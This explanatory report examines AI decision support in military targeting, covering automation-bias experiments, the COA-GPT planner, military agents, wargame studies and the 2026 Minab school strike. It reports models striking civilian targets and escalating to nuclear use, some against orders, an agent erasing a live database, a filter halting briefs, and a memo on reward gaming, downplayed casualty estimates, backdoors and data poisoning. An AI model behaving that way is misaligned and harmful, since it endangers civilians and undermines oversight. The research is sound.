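This is close to 516, so the count appears to include every easy round with AI advice, right or wrong. Cadets could make this error only in the roughly 258 trials where the advice was wrong, and 20 out of 258 is 7.8 per cent. The 8.3 per cent in the table comes from a statistical model limited to those trials, which also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. It is the relevant figure for what happens when the machine is wrong.

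The same arithmetic undermines the figure for algorithm aversion. If about 258 trials had correct advice, cadets "rejected" it in 229 of them, or 89 per cent. Hardly anyone distrusts AI that much, so most of these cadets had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. In practice, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 199 of their first answers would have matched the correct advice, leaving 59 disagreements, of which only about 30 were real rejections.

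Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more prone to aversion than to bias, and that cadets were no less averse than the public. Neither conclusion is reliable if the count includes people who agreed with the AI from the start. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The public was right in only 52 per cent of the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so it probably gave many more wrong first answers than the cadets did. Yet both groups switched to the right answer at similar rates, in about one in ten trials with correct advice. Cadets may therefore have made better use of good advice than the published comparison suggests.

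The result on automation bias is more reliable. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. Cadets probably gave more right first answers and so had more chances to be misled, yet they followed wrong advice less than half as often.

It is less clear why the cadets and the public differed. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in military decisions and AI may be responsible, but they did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. In their model, neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. The difference could also come from who was in each group, since West Point selects its students and the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets received a small amount of course credit for taking part.

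### From ten trials to a night shift

The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took theirs three years later, after chatbots had made AI far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft's wings does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but greater familiarity with AI could well have changed the decision to trust an algorithm.

The results may also not apply to serving officers. Cadets have never approved a real strike, and 20 years in the army could make a person more sceptical of machines or more used to accepting them. The course director invited 529 cadets, of whom 45 per cent completed the survey, and these volunteers may have been more careful than the rest.

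The experiment also could not measure missed warnings, because participants always saw an aircraft and, except in the control rounds, always received an opinion. At Dhahran in 1991, the Patriot system gave no warning. A cadet who is good at rejecting wrong labels might still fail to notice a missile that the software has lost.

The West Point experiment differs most from a headquarters in its pattern of errors. Its AI was wrong half the time, and the median participant finished the whole survey in 12 minutes. In the 1993 flight simulator, the effect of steady reliability appeared only after about 20 minutes. An officer on a night shift might see hundreds of nominations, nearly all of them correct, while also answering the telephone. The West Point results are weak evidence of how that officer would treat the next nomination.

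Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, whether it was an AI or a human. This is sensible if the description is accurate, but here it was unrelated to the quality of the advice, which the researchers set at random. A cadet who relies on a test record needs one from tests in conditions like those of the next battle.

### Advice that people cannot check

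People followed random advice far more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In a simulated drone campaign, 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online were warned that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, some with an enemy symbol and some with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

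The robot told people it could be wrong, and its opinions were random. When it disagreed with them, people reversed their answer in 58 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Accuracy in those trials fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online. In the laboratory, the robot's physical presence made no difference compared with showing it on a screen. Online, a robot that talked like a person persuaded people only slightly more often than one that displayed text.

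Those figures are not directly comparable with the cadets' 8.3 per cent, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, and in some of them the robot happened to be right. The tasks also differed in a way that probably explains much of the gap. Cadets could look at the wing again and compare it with the guide, whereas participants in the drone task could no longer see the evidence and never learned whether earlier answers had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. Those who gave in had also been less confident, averaging 49 per cent in the laboratory, compared with 66 per cent for those who kept their answers.

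An officer who sees only a red symbol on a map is in much the same position as the drone participants, but one who also has the original video on the next screen, and time to open it, is closer to the cadets.

Some military advice cannot be checked against a correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. The cadets then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 30 cadets changed their choice. The robot persuaded 49 per cent of its cadets and the human 48 per cent. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their choices without it. Even so, the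 order in which a system presents considerations could influence whom an officer puts at risk.

### What senior officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment in which senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in hypothetical military AI systems. Each officer rated nine systems, which varied at random in nine features, including precision, purpose, autonomy, regulation and the number of civilians killed. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate how each one affected trust, on a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

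Officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 at the highest number. Officers also trusted regulated systems more, with little difference between American and international rules. Whether China or Russia used the same technology had no clear effect.

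These officers clearly do not trust AI indiscriminately, but the survey measured their attitudes and did not test whether they would accept or reject a machine's recommendation. It also included each system's precision, which a commander in a new war may not know. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve technologies they do not trust. If so, a sceptical survey answer is weak evidence that an officer will stop a bad strike.

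### Training and better interfaces

The best recent evidence on training comes from medicine. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the summary of a research talk, reports that a course in using AI raised physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. Physicians who took the course were still susceptible to bad advice. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, trained physicians could consult a language model or ignore it. Those who received erroneous recommendations were 14 percentage points less accurate than the others.

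The talk summary describes this as a drop from the level of physicians working without AI, but the trial's comparison group received error-free AI advice. Part of the gap may therefore come from the benefit of correct advice rather than harm from the errors.

Interface proposals often have the software explain its recommendation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. For the barn by the river, a paragraph about why the program identified a launcher might make the label more persuasive, whereas a marked frame of video would let the major see the irrigation pipes.

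Another approach, "cognitive forcing", interrupts automatic acceptance, for instance by making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In one-off decisions, this has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But in a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, three forcing methods failed, especially among participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

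Forcing people to think also has drawbacks. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the most effective methods were often the ones users found most frustrating, and too much interruption can make performance worse. An officer with 36 seconds for each target will look for a way to skip an extra step.

Participants in the aircraft experiments and the drone experiment answered before they saw any advice, which is already a forcing method. Many military systems show the label first, so the cadets' 8.3 per cent may understate how often the same people would accept a wrong label in normal use.

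*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of a less intrusive method. Physicians learn how accurate the model generally is, and a colour shows its confidence in each case. The colours can help only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. The registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences lists 50 participants, so the trial could easily miss a modest effect.

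### How many errors survive review

The cadets' 8.3 per cent understates the share of machine errors that would get past them, because sometimes a person makes the same mistake as the machine and the advice only confirms it. If cadets' first answers were right as often as during practice, about 59 of the 258 trials with wrong advice started with a wrong answer. Adding the 20 in which cadets switched gives 79 wrong final answers, so about 31 per cent of the AI's errors would have got past them.

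The mammogram results give the radiologists' catch rates directly, at about 45 per cent for the most experienced and 20 per cent for the least. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so none of these rates will carry over exactly to a targeting cell, but they give a plausible range. The table shows how many errors would survive review in 1,000 nominations, calculated by multiplying the number of wrong nominations by the share that reviewers miss.

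| Reviewer catches | System 90% accurate | System 95% accurate | System 99% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% of errors | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| 45% of errors | 55 | about 28 | about 6 |
| 20% of errors | 80 | 40 | 8 |

If an army improves its software from 90 to 95 per cent accuracy, the number of errors in every 1,000 recommendations falls from 100 to 50. If reviewers still catch 70 per cent of the errors, the number they miss falls from 30 to 15. If the better software makes them stop looking closely and they catch only 20 per cent, they miss 40. Halving the software's errors reduces the number that get past reviewers only if the share they miss less than doubles.

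A large enough gain in accuracy outweighs even very poor review. With the worst reviewers, a 99 per cent accurate system leaves only 8 errors in 1,000 nominations. But the army may use the time it saves to nominate more targets. With 10,000 nominations, the same system and reviewers leave 80 errors, as many as the worst reviewers let through in 1,000 nominations from the 90 per cent accurate system.

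## Language models and software agents in war planning

Each nomination in these calculations is either right or wrong, but a written plan is harder to judge because it can contain dozens of correct statements and still fail over something it leaves out. Language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, can now draft such plans. Wood and colleagues report vendors' claims that these models add briefings, draft reports and explanations in prose to older decision support. Palantir's MetaConstellation, which merges data from satellites, radars and social media posts, also lets users ask questions in plain English. Computer vision still detects the tanks, but a language model can then summarise what forty such detections and a day of intercepted calls seem to mean, and propose what to do.

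Drinkall (2025) lists the American contracts in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. One of these is Thunderforge, under which Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft have been developing software since March 2025 to draft plans and orders for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Palantir has reportedly built Anthropic's Claude into Maven. In August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to a portal that already offered Gemini, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

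### How COA-GPT drafts a plan

Two researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, published the workings of a planning assistant down to the wording of its prompts. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo without any further training. They tested it in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, where 16 friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. The process has six steps:

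1. **Standing instructions.** The prompt gives the model the role of a commander's assistant and a few lines of doctrine, such as the names of the main forms of attack. It allows two commands: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit.
2. **Intent.** The commander writes what the force has to achieve, here to cross by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and take the objective.
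3. **Map state.** The prompt gives the coordinates of four bridges and lists every unit's number, type, side and position. One version also receives a picture of the map.
4. **Draft.** Within seconds, the model returns a named course of action with a short rationale and one command for each friendly unit.
5. **Feedback.** Software draws the plan as arrows on the map. The commander types changes, and the model rewrites it.
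6. **Simulation.** Once the commander approves, ordinary software converts the commands into moves in the game, runs the battle several times and counts the losses.

The model does not simulate possible battles before it writes the draft, so a plan can look orderly without being feasible. Even the sample plan in the published prompt uses a "move" command that is not one of the two allowed, and its entry for an aviation unit gives an order to an infantry unit. A short conventional program could find both mistakes by comparing each command with the list of units.

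Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version and simulated each plan ten times. Without feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than programs that had learned by playing the game, one of which needed 112,000 practice battles. The best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's average score. However, the human feedback was always to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft, then split the ground force and attack the artillery. Part of the gain from feedback therefore came from a person's tactical idea, which the model turned into commands.

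COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the expert or the older programs, probably because it gave each unit one order at the start, while the others could direct their units throughout. The score partly obscured these losses because it added 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and subtracted 10 for each friendly unit lost. A plan that lost five more friendly units and destroyed five more enemy units would receive the same score. The enemy followed a script, defending fixed positions and flying one patrol route, and did not adapt.

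*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, by the Italian Army major Gallitelli (2025), uses the example of COA-GPT to warn against relying on simulated scores. A commander who ranks plans by these scores will overlook whatever they leave out. Gallitelli compares them to the body counts of the Vietnam War, which units inflated to please their superiors and which only 2 per cent of American commanders considered an effective measure.

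The Army has kept developing the system, and soldiers tried it in a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Leaders could convey their intent by drawing on a shared map, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). "We are not replacing Soldiers with AI", said the programme's manager, Amar Marathe. The Army expects planning times to fall from days or hours to seconds, but has given no figures on the quality of the plans.

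### Agents and the Agent Network

The 2024 version of COA-GPT stopped after each draft and waited for a person, whereas a software agent carries out several steps between human checks. The language model chooses an action, such as searching a database. Other software performs the action and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next action.

Suppose the major at the river asks an agent for ways to attack the launcher by the barn. The agent looks up the track, searches the no-strike list, checks the fire-control software to see which batteries have shells, drafts three plans and sends back a one-page summary. A staff officer doing this by hand would have looked at each source and might have noticed that the track came from a single camera.

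Developers can also divide the work among several agents. *IFPV*, a planning system from 2026, uses four agents, called Pathfinder, Analyst, Planner and Validator, and tests their plans in a simulation. *IFPV* (2026) reports that the system improved mission success by 19.4 per cent and cut operational cost by 41.7 per cent compared with a language model that planned in one step.

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and the veteran-led company Lumbra are among the main contractors, and the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promises rigorous testing and states that the tool "does not autonomously select or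 strike targets". That statement leaves open how much the tool narrows the commander's choice. For example, if agents examine 500 possible targets and present three, the software has set aside 497 before the commander decides.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* collects several concerns. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so it will give false answers to tasks that need more. This limit applies to a model working alone, but an agent can pass a weapon-target assignment problem to optimisation software.

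Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company, worried more about "a confident one running without a leash". He mentioned a company whose agent had erased a live database. He said he had also seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, which is why staffs will want them. A Pentagon intelligence security official from outside the programme said many offices were building their own agents, and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

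### What planning models leave out

The best evidence on recent models comes from a test of mission analysis, the planning stage in which a staff works out the problem before anyone proposes a course of action. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory documents. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the resulting briefs. Another language model graded them, and it agreed with human planners about as well as they agreed with one another.

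The best model met 62 per cent of the requirements. Across all models, the pass rate was 58 per cent for facts stated in one document, 49 per cent for conclusions that combined several facts, and 33 per cent for judgements that a planner had to infer. The models did worst at working out what else a commander would need to know before deciding. About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions. A typical brief contained three to five mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating a moderately confident claim as confirmed.

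Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not ask human staffs to write briefs, so it is not known whether a tired staff would do better or worse than 62 per cent. Either way, the high proportion of omissions makes human review difficult, because an officer can check each sentence of a brief against the documents but can find what is missing only by reading the documents in full. The longest set has 243,000 characters, or roughly 40,000 words, and takes over two and a half hours to read. In the Air Force's DASH experiments, judges assessed whether finished plans were viable, which does not show whether the planner had noticed everything that mattered.

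A content filter could also cut off a model's output during a war, a failure that would be obvious but badly timed. The filter of one model, Claude Fable 5.1, cut off every brief on one crisis and four out of five on another, in mid-sentence and without explanation. A headquarters that depends on a commercial model needs to know before a war which subjects will trigger the model's filter.

### Strikes on civilian targets in simulated wars

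Drinkall tested whether models stay within the laws of war when a crisis develops over many turns. He ran 90 simulations of an air conflict, 30 with each of three models. The simulations were split evenly among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each simulation, a single model controlled six invented countries for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30, which included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets such as a power station.

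He counted the civilian strikes, which he treated as clear legal violations, and the dual-use strikes, whose legality depends on the circumstances. He also gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty value based on three past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 20 of 30 | About 10 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
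| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Casualty value per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Casualty value per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

The region made little difference to the civilian strikes. The choice of model mattered more, although chance could explain the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5. For every model, simulations with any civilian strikes averaged about five, so the models differed mainly in how often their simulations had any. The six countries reacted to each other's attacks, so retaliation could explain why these simulations averaged several strikes, and also why the casualty values rose over time.

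A short test can easily miss such strikes. Six countries taking up to three actions in each of 14 turns can take at most 252 actions, so LLaMA-3.1's 3.47 civilian strikes are about 1.4 per cent of that maximum. If strikes were that common and evenly spread, a tester who examined 50 actions would have about an even chance of seeing none.

These results do not show what a military system would recommend. Half of the actions on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and no human officers played the same game for comparison. Newer models have since replaced all three. But the menu labelled the hospital as a hospital, so poor intelligence cannot explain why a model chose to bomb it.

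*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 situations from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The leading commercial models mostly complied with the law. Small models that could run on a device at the front broke it in nearly 70 per cent of the cases where a legal limit applied. Results also got worse when the researchers withheld information or compressed the models to fit on weaker hardware. A unit that loses its connection may face all these conditions at once, with only a small, compressed model and incomplete information. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering reduced the violations.

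Testing whether a model knows the rules is easier than testing how it behaves. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests this knowledge with 519 prompts based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations. A model that answers them correctly may still choose an unlawful strike many turns into a crisis.

### Escalation in wargames

Two 2024 studies put language models in charge of countries in a crisis. Rivera and colleagues used invented nations and found that most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues used a crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive than national security experts and that their choices changed with details of the scenario. A 2025 study of 12 later models found that better reasoning did not solve the problem and that some models launched nuclear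 strikes against orders, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

Newer models still escalate in war games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

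GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Still, a headquarters usually uses fast software when time is short, and a test without time pressure could have made GPT-5.2 look safe.

A much larger study found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend one action in each of 151 separate situations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crises, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, though nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

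Repetition explains only part of the difference. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2 per cent chance on each turn would produce nuclear use in

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28 per cent

of games, well below the rates he observed. Opponents who kept raising the stakes probably account for much of the rest. A test of single answers may therefore say little about an agent that advises throughout a crisis.

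Jensen and colleagues also gave each model every prompt five times, with the options in a new order each time. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike increased the rate of nuclear choices by up to 8 percentage points.

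An officer who asks a model only once cannot know that a second try would have produced the opposite recommendation. A more consistent model is not necessarily more restrained. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in these crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

### How errors enter and spread

A language model generates plausible text, which may be false. If a planner asks which units can reach the barn, the model might name a battery that left yesterday, and word the answer as confidently as if the battery were still there. Errors can also grow as agents pass text along. For example, one agent reads "rocket launcher, 87 per cent, single camera" and writes "a rocket launcher beside the barn". The next agent plans as if the launcher were confirmed, and no later agent or human reader can tell that the identification was uncertain.

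Errors compound over an agent's steps, as they do when the Air Force joins separate tools. If each step is 99 per cent accurate, a chain of 20 independent steps is right about 82 per cent of the time. Checking after every step and catching 70 per cent of the errors would raise this to about 94 per cent. The gain would be smaller if the checking agent used the same model as the planner, because the two would tend to make the same mistakes.

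*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides the technical failures into sabotage and misalignment. An enemy could corrupt a model's training data, feed it false sensor readings in battle, or tamper with it so that it behaves normally in tests but turns against its operators when a trigger appears. In the memo's example of ordinary use, agents read civilians' social media posts reporting unusual military movements. An enemy could also write such posts, perhaps to draw fire onto an empty or crowded field.

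Misalignment means that the software pursues something other than what its operators want, without any sabotage. The memo gives these examples:

- Developers reward a system for confirmed targets, and it learns to prefer minor targets that are easy to confirm.
- A system that learned to follow doctrine performs badly against an enemy with irregular tactics.
- A system plays down its estimate of civilian casualties because a higher one would get in the way of the mission.
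- A system recommends escalation because it gives too little weight to the political consequences.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways report that researchers have observed the technical failures in experiments with leading models, and they infer that the same failures could occur in military systems. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't indicate how often the failures would occur.

The memo also lists institutional failures, including automation bias, loss of skill and confirmation bias (the tendency to accept what one already expects). Confirmation bias is especially dangerous when a model tells people what they want to hear, because most of its errors would then be the kind the reviewer is least likely to look for.

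A written explanation does not solve this, because it may not show how the model reached its answer. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn. Jensen and colleagues asked for a short rationale with every answer, so a model that gave opposite recommendations on the same facts could give a justification for each. An officer can test an explanation by changing the fact it relies on. If the agent's stated reason for recommending howitzers is that the drone is low on fuel, but it still recommends them when the drone has a full tank, fuel was probably not the reason.

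### Narrow tasks, database checks and more options

Supporters of these tools generally propose narrower uses than running a war. CSET's proposal for ammunition resupply, for example, covers one limited staff job. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) describes a wider move towards smaller models that developers train on military tasks and users can control more closely. Small general-purpose models did worst in the tests by Li and colleagues, so developers of a small specialised model would have to show that its training had fixed the problem.

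Harvard's Belfer Center argues that agents could reduce groupthink and give commanders options their staffs would not have considered. This is plausible, since people who plan together tend to share assumptions and may hesitate to contradict a general.

Each safeguard deals with some failures and leaves others:

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give the model one narrow task | Errors that build up over many steps, and poor accuracy, which is easier to measure on one task | Planted data, or a wrong answer within the task |
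| Compare every claim with a database | Units that do not exist, wrong coordinates, weapons out of range | False or outdated entries, and facts that nobody recorded |
| Ask again with different wording | Answers that depend on chance or phrasing | An error that the model makes every time |
| Simulate the plan | Orders that the units cannot carry out | Enemy behaviour that the simulation leaves out |
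| Present several options | A poor plan that looks good on its own | An error that all the options share |

Database checks are probably the easiest of these to carry out, because ordinary software can do them without relying on another language model's judgement. They would have caught both mistakes in COA-GPT's sample plan, but not the clinic's absence from the no-strike list.

Giving a commander several options helps only if the options differ in ways that matter. An agent might offer the major three plans, one using howitzers, one rockets and one a drone. Their costs and flight times differ, but all three assume that the object beside the barn is a launcher. A more useful set would include sending the drone back for another look. The major could also use cognitive forcing by having an officer sketch a plan from the original reports before anyone reads the agent's summary.

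## The Iran war of 2026 and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American staffs had practised with the Maven Smart System for years but had never used it in a war of this size. On the morning of the attack, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to most accounts, American planners mistook the school for a naval building, but accounts differ on how much the software contributed to the mistake.

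### What Maven did in Operation Epic Fury

During the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into a common operational picture. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a Palantir conference in March that staffs also used it to find the friendly unit best placed to attack a target and to generate courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions to use.

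Accounts differ on what the language model inside Maven contributed. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders could use Anthropic's Claude to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. After an attack, Maven and Claude together could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents, and says such models are a long way from making targeting decisions. Both accounts could be right if the lists came from sorting entries analysts wrote years earlier.

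The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. More than 1,000 of them were struck in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Over the next 37 days the average was about 320 a day, or one every four and a half minutes.

These intervals do not measure how long anyone spent on a target, because officers work in parallel and can prepare many strikes before a war begins. If 50 officers had divided the first day's 1,000 targets among them, each would have had 24 minutes per target in an eight-hour shift, while ten officers would have had less than five. The Pentagon's totals do not include the number of reviewers.

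The totals also count targets struck rather than targets the software proposed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven, with Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, about as many as American and Israeli forces struck. Either the staffs accepted almost every suggestion, or reporters have confused the number of targets suggested with the number struck.

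The White House said that every target was a legitimate military one. It listed more than 2,000 command posts, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, which together make up less than two-fifths of all targets. Klare notes that The New York Times and others found destroyed civilian facilities.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign as head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The number of targets supports his claim that decisions were faster, but not that they were smarter. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz.

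Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Harper reports that in September Stanley asked whether the Pentagon's supply chains could support a war at this pace for months or years, and said the department did not yet understand its own logistics data well enough.

### The strike and the death toll

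Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the attack on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school happened before midday, amid hundreds of American and Israeli strikes that morning. Neither country claimed responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran, without giving evidence, and an Israeli military spokesperson said they knew of no Israeli strikes in the area.

The physical evidence points to the United States. Video that the investigative group Bellingcat located shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval facility next to the school that day, and experts found that fragments matched Tomahawk parts. Just Security notes that no other country in the war is known to operate the missile. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but the US military has not formally accepted responsibility.

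Accounts differ on how many missiles hit the school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's investigation counted two on the school and its grounds. Just Security describes at least three strikes. One missile aimed at the base next door might have hit the school by mistake, but several are unlikely to have done so. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) states that a United Nations fact-finding mission also rejected the idea that the school was hit by accident during an attack on the base.

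Estimates of the number of people killed range from about 150 to 175. The UN mission counted at least 156, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Iran's foreign ministry said 168 people died, according to Middle East Eye, and Lawfare reports at least 175 deaths. Estimates of the number of children killed range from more than 100, in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, to at least 123, in Bloomberg's investigation. Airwars records names and ages, so its count is easier to check than the others but may leave out victims it could not identify.

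### From naval building to target

The mistake began years before the war. The table lists the steps that led to it and the kind of evidence for each.

| Step | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Iran separates the building from the naval base, between 2013 and 2016 | Satellite images, which several news organisations examined |
| The building becomes a school | Satellite images and public listings, though the opening date is uncertain |
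| The American targeting database keeps it as a naval facility | Unnamed officials, in several outlets |
| In 2019, an analyst records the change in a tool with no link to that database | The Los Angeles Times' account of the inquiry |
| Later reviews leave the entry as it is | The same account |
| The Pentagon cuts its civilian-protection staff | Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the unreleased inquiry |
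| A staff nominates the building and a commander approves it | Accounts of normal procedure, with no public record of who decided or what they saw |
| Missiles hit the school | Video, fragments and satellite images |

The history of the building and the strike itself are well documented, but accounts of what happened in between, inside American intelligence and the targeting staffs, come almost entirely from anonymous sources.

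According to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, and separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016. The New York Times (2026) dates the fence to between 2013 and 2016 and found that the watchtowers had been removed. Officials told the newspaper that the building had not always been a school, though it is unclear exactly when the school opened. The Post says the school may still have had ties to the Revolutionary Guards' navy, but such ties would not make a school full of children a military target.

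The rest of the site remained military. WAAV-AM's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that American officials told NBC an active Revolutionary Guards missile facility stood nearby. The mistake concerned one building in the compound, so a reviewer could have correctly confirmed that the Guards still used the compound without noticing the school. This may help explain why several reviews missed the mistake.

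The analyst who noticed the change in 2019 noted it in a digital intelligence tool that did not feed the official target database, and the commanders never received the note. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. According to The Decoder's summary of the Los Angeles Times report, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, and American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

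Old pictures are only part of the explanation. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall and the separate entrances had been there for about three years by then, and an analyst noticed that same year that the site had changed. The pictures were probably recent enough to show the conversion to someone who compared them with older ones, but a reviewer who only checked that the building still stood could easily have missed it.

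Newer images would have made the school easier to identify. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* describes painted walls, play areas and sports fields in recent satellite pictures. Reuters found that even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

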